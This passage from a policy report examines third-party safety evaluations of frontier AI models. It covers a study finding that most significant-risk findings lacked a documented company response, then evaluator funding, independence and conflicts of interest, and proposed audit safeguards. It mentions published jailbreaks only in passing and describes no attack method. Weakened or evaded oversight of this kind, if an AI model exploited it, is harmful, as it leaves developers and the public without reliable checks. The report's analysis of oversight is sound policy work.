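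*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that the company and an oversight body receive the full report, including confidential information, while the public receives a statement in a fixed format giving the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. If the UK and US institutes had published such a statement about Claude Opus 4, readers would have known whether the institutes agreed with Anthropic.

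### Whether companies act on published findings

The cases in the table are prominent, and companies may respond differently to less famous findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on 18 November 2026. It counted responses to 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

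| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate company response on public record | 154 (86%) |

A finding was included in the 211 only if it was empirical and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public frameworks. A company therefore cannot easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant to the risks it says it cares about. Casper and colleagues also set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

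A finding counted as having a response only if the company made a specific change to reduce the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, qualified.

Companies may have fixed some of the other 154 problems without saying so. If a university team publishes a jailbreak and the company retrains its filter the next week without telling anyone, the public is safer, but the finding still counts as having no documented response. Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers find a way around it. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share with no adequate response would fall from 86% to 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they fixed close to half or close to none.

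The choice of reports may also affect the figure. Some of the best-documented repairs followed private testing that developers described themselves, as with ChatGPT agent. The study drew on reports that evaluators had published, so it may have missed many private findings that led to repairs. It would also have missed private findings that companies ignored, so the omission could bias the figure in either direction.

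A documented response shows that a company made a change, but not that the change worked. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent before any outsider had reported on its patches.

Governments responded even less visibly. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of the 40 involved binding action. The caveat about private fixes applies less here because governments generally have to publish binding rules, though they can also pressure a company privately.

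The paper finds only "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify, which is a fair reading of its numbers. It compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even a duty to reply publicly to each significant finding would help, because outsiders could then tell a quiet fix from a decision to do nothing.

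Casper also co-wrote the access taxonomy and the auditing proposal. The three works support each other, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they should not count as three independent judgements that the current system is too weak.

### How independent the evaluators are

Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not receive its next model, and may lose a client if the company is paying it. Even UK AISI, which is publicly funded, lost early access to some models in September 2026.

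*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few outside evaluators appear in many developers' reports, and that developers fund some of them. Most of the remaining money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. An evaluator can avoid company money by relying on a foundation, but if one foundation supports several evaluators, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper covers only what the organisations disclose.

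Good tests are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios that realistic hacking tests would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten such tests could cost a million dollars, not including the cost of running them on a model.

In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of the danger when auditors depend on a few large clients. They recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors. The paper has several authors from organisations that could gain from more auditing, including AVERI,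 METR and Apollo Research, but the safeguards it recommends would also restrict those organisations.

METR has faced the most personal criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

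METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

METR's answer on funding is strong, although it has accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its answer on timing is only partly reassuring, since people usually discuss a board seat before they take it, and readers do not know when those discussions began. Such ties are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm. A waiting period and full disclosure would solve much of the problem without excluding the people who know most about the models.

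The two accusations also imply opposite biases, since ties to a company might lead an evaluator to understate danger, while a strong belief in catastrophic risk might lead it to overstate danger. METR's reviews don't clearly support either accusation, because METR agreed with Anthropic that certain risks were low but sharply criticised the evidence. The better test of bias is whether others can check the reasoning, and the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment make that difficult.

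The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and has a reason to keep them satisfied. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems in 2025, but competitors also have a reason to find fault and to learn each other's secrets. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but that relying only on "their goodwill" was not sufficient.

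*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, an objection that would apply even if evaluators were perfectly independent. The essay argues that caution is warranted when experts disagree so widely about a possible extinction risk. But if outsiders have to find the danger, a company can proceed whenever they fail to find it.

This problem is serious when evaluators get a week with a model and the company presents the lack of an alarming result as reassurance. It applies much less when reviewers examine whether the company has proved its case, as METR did for Opus 4.6 in May 2026.
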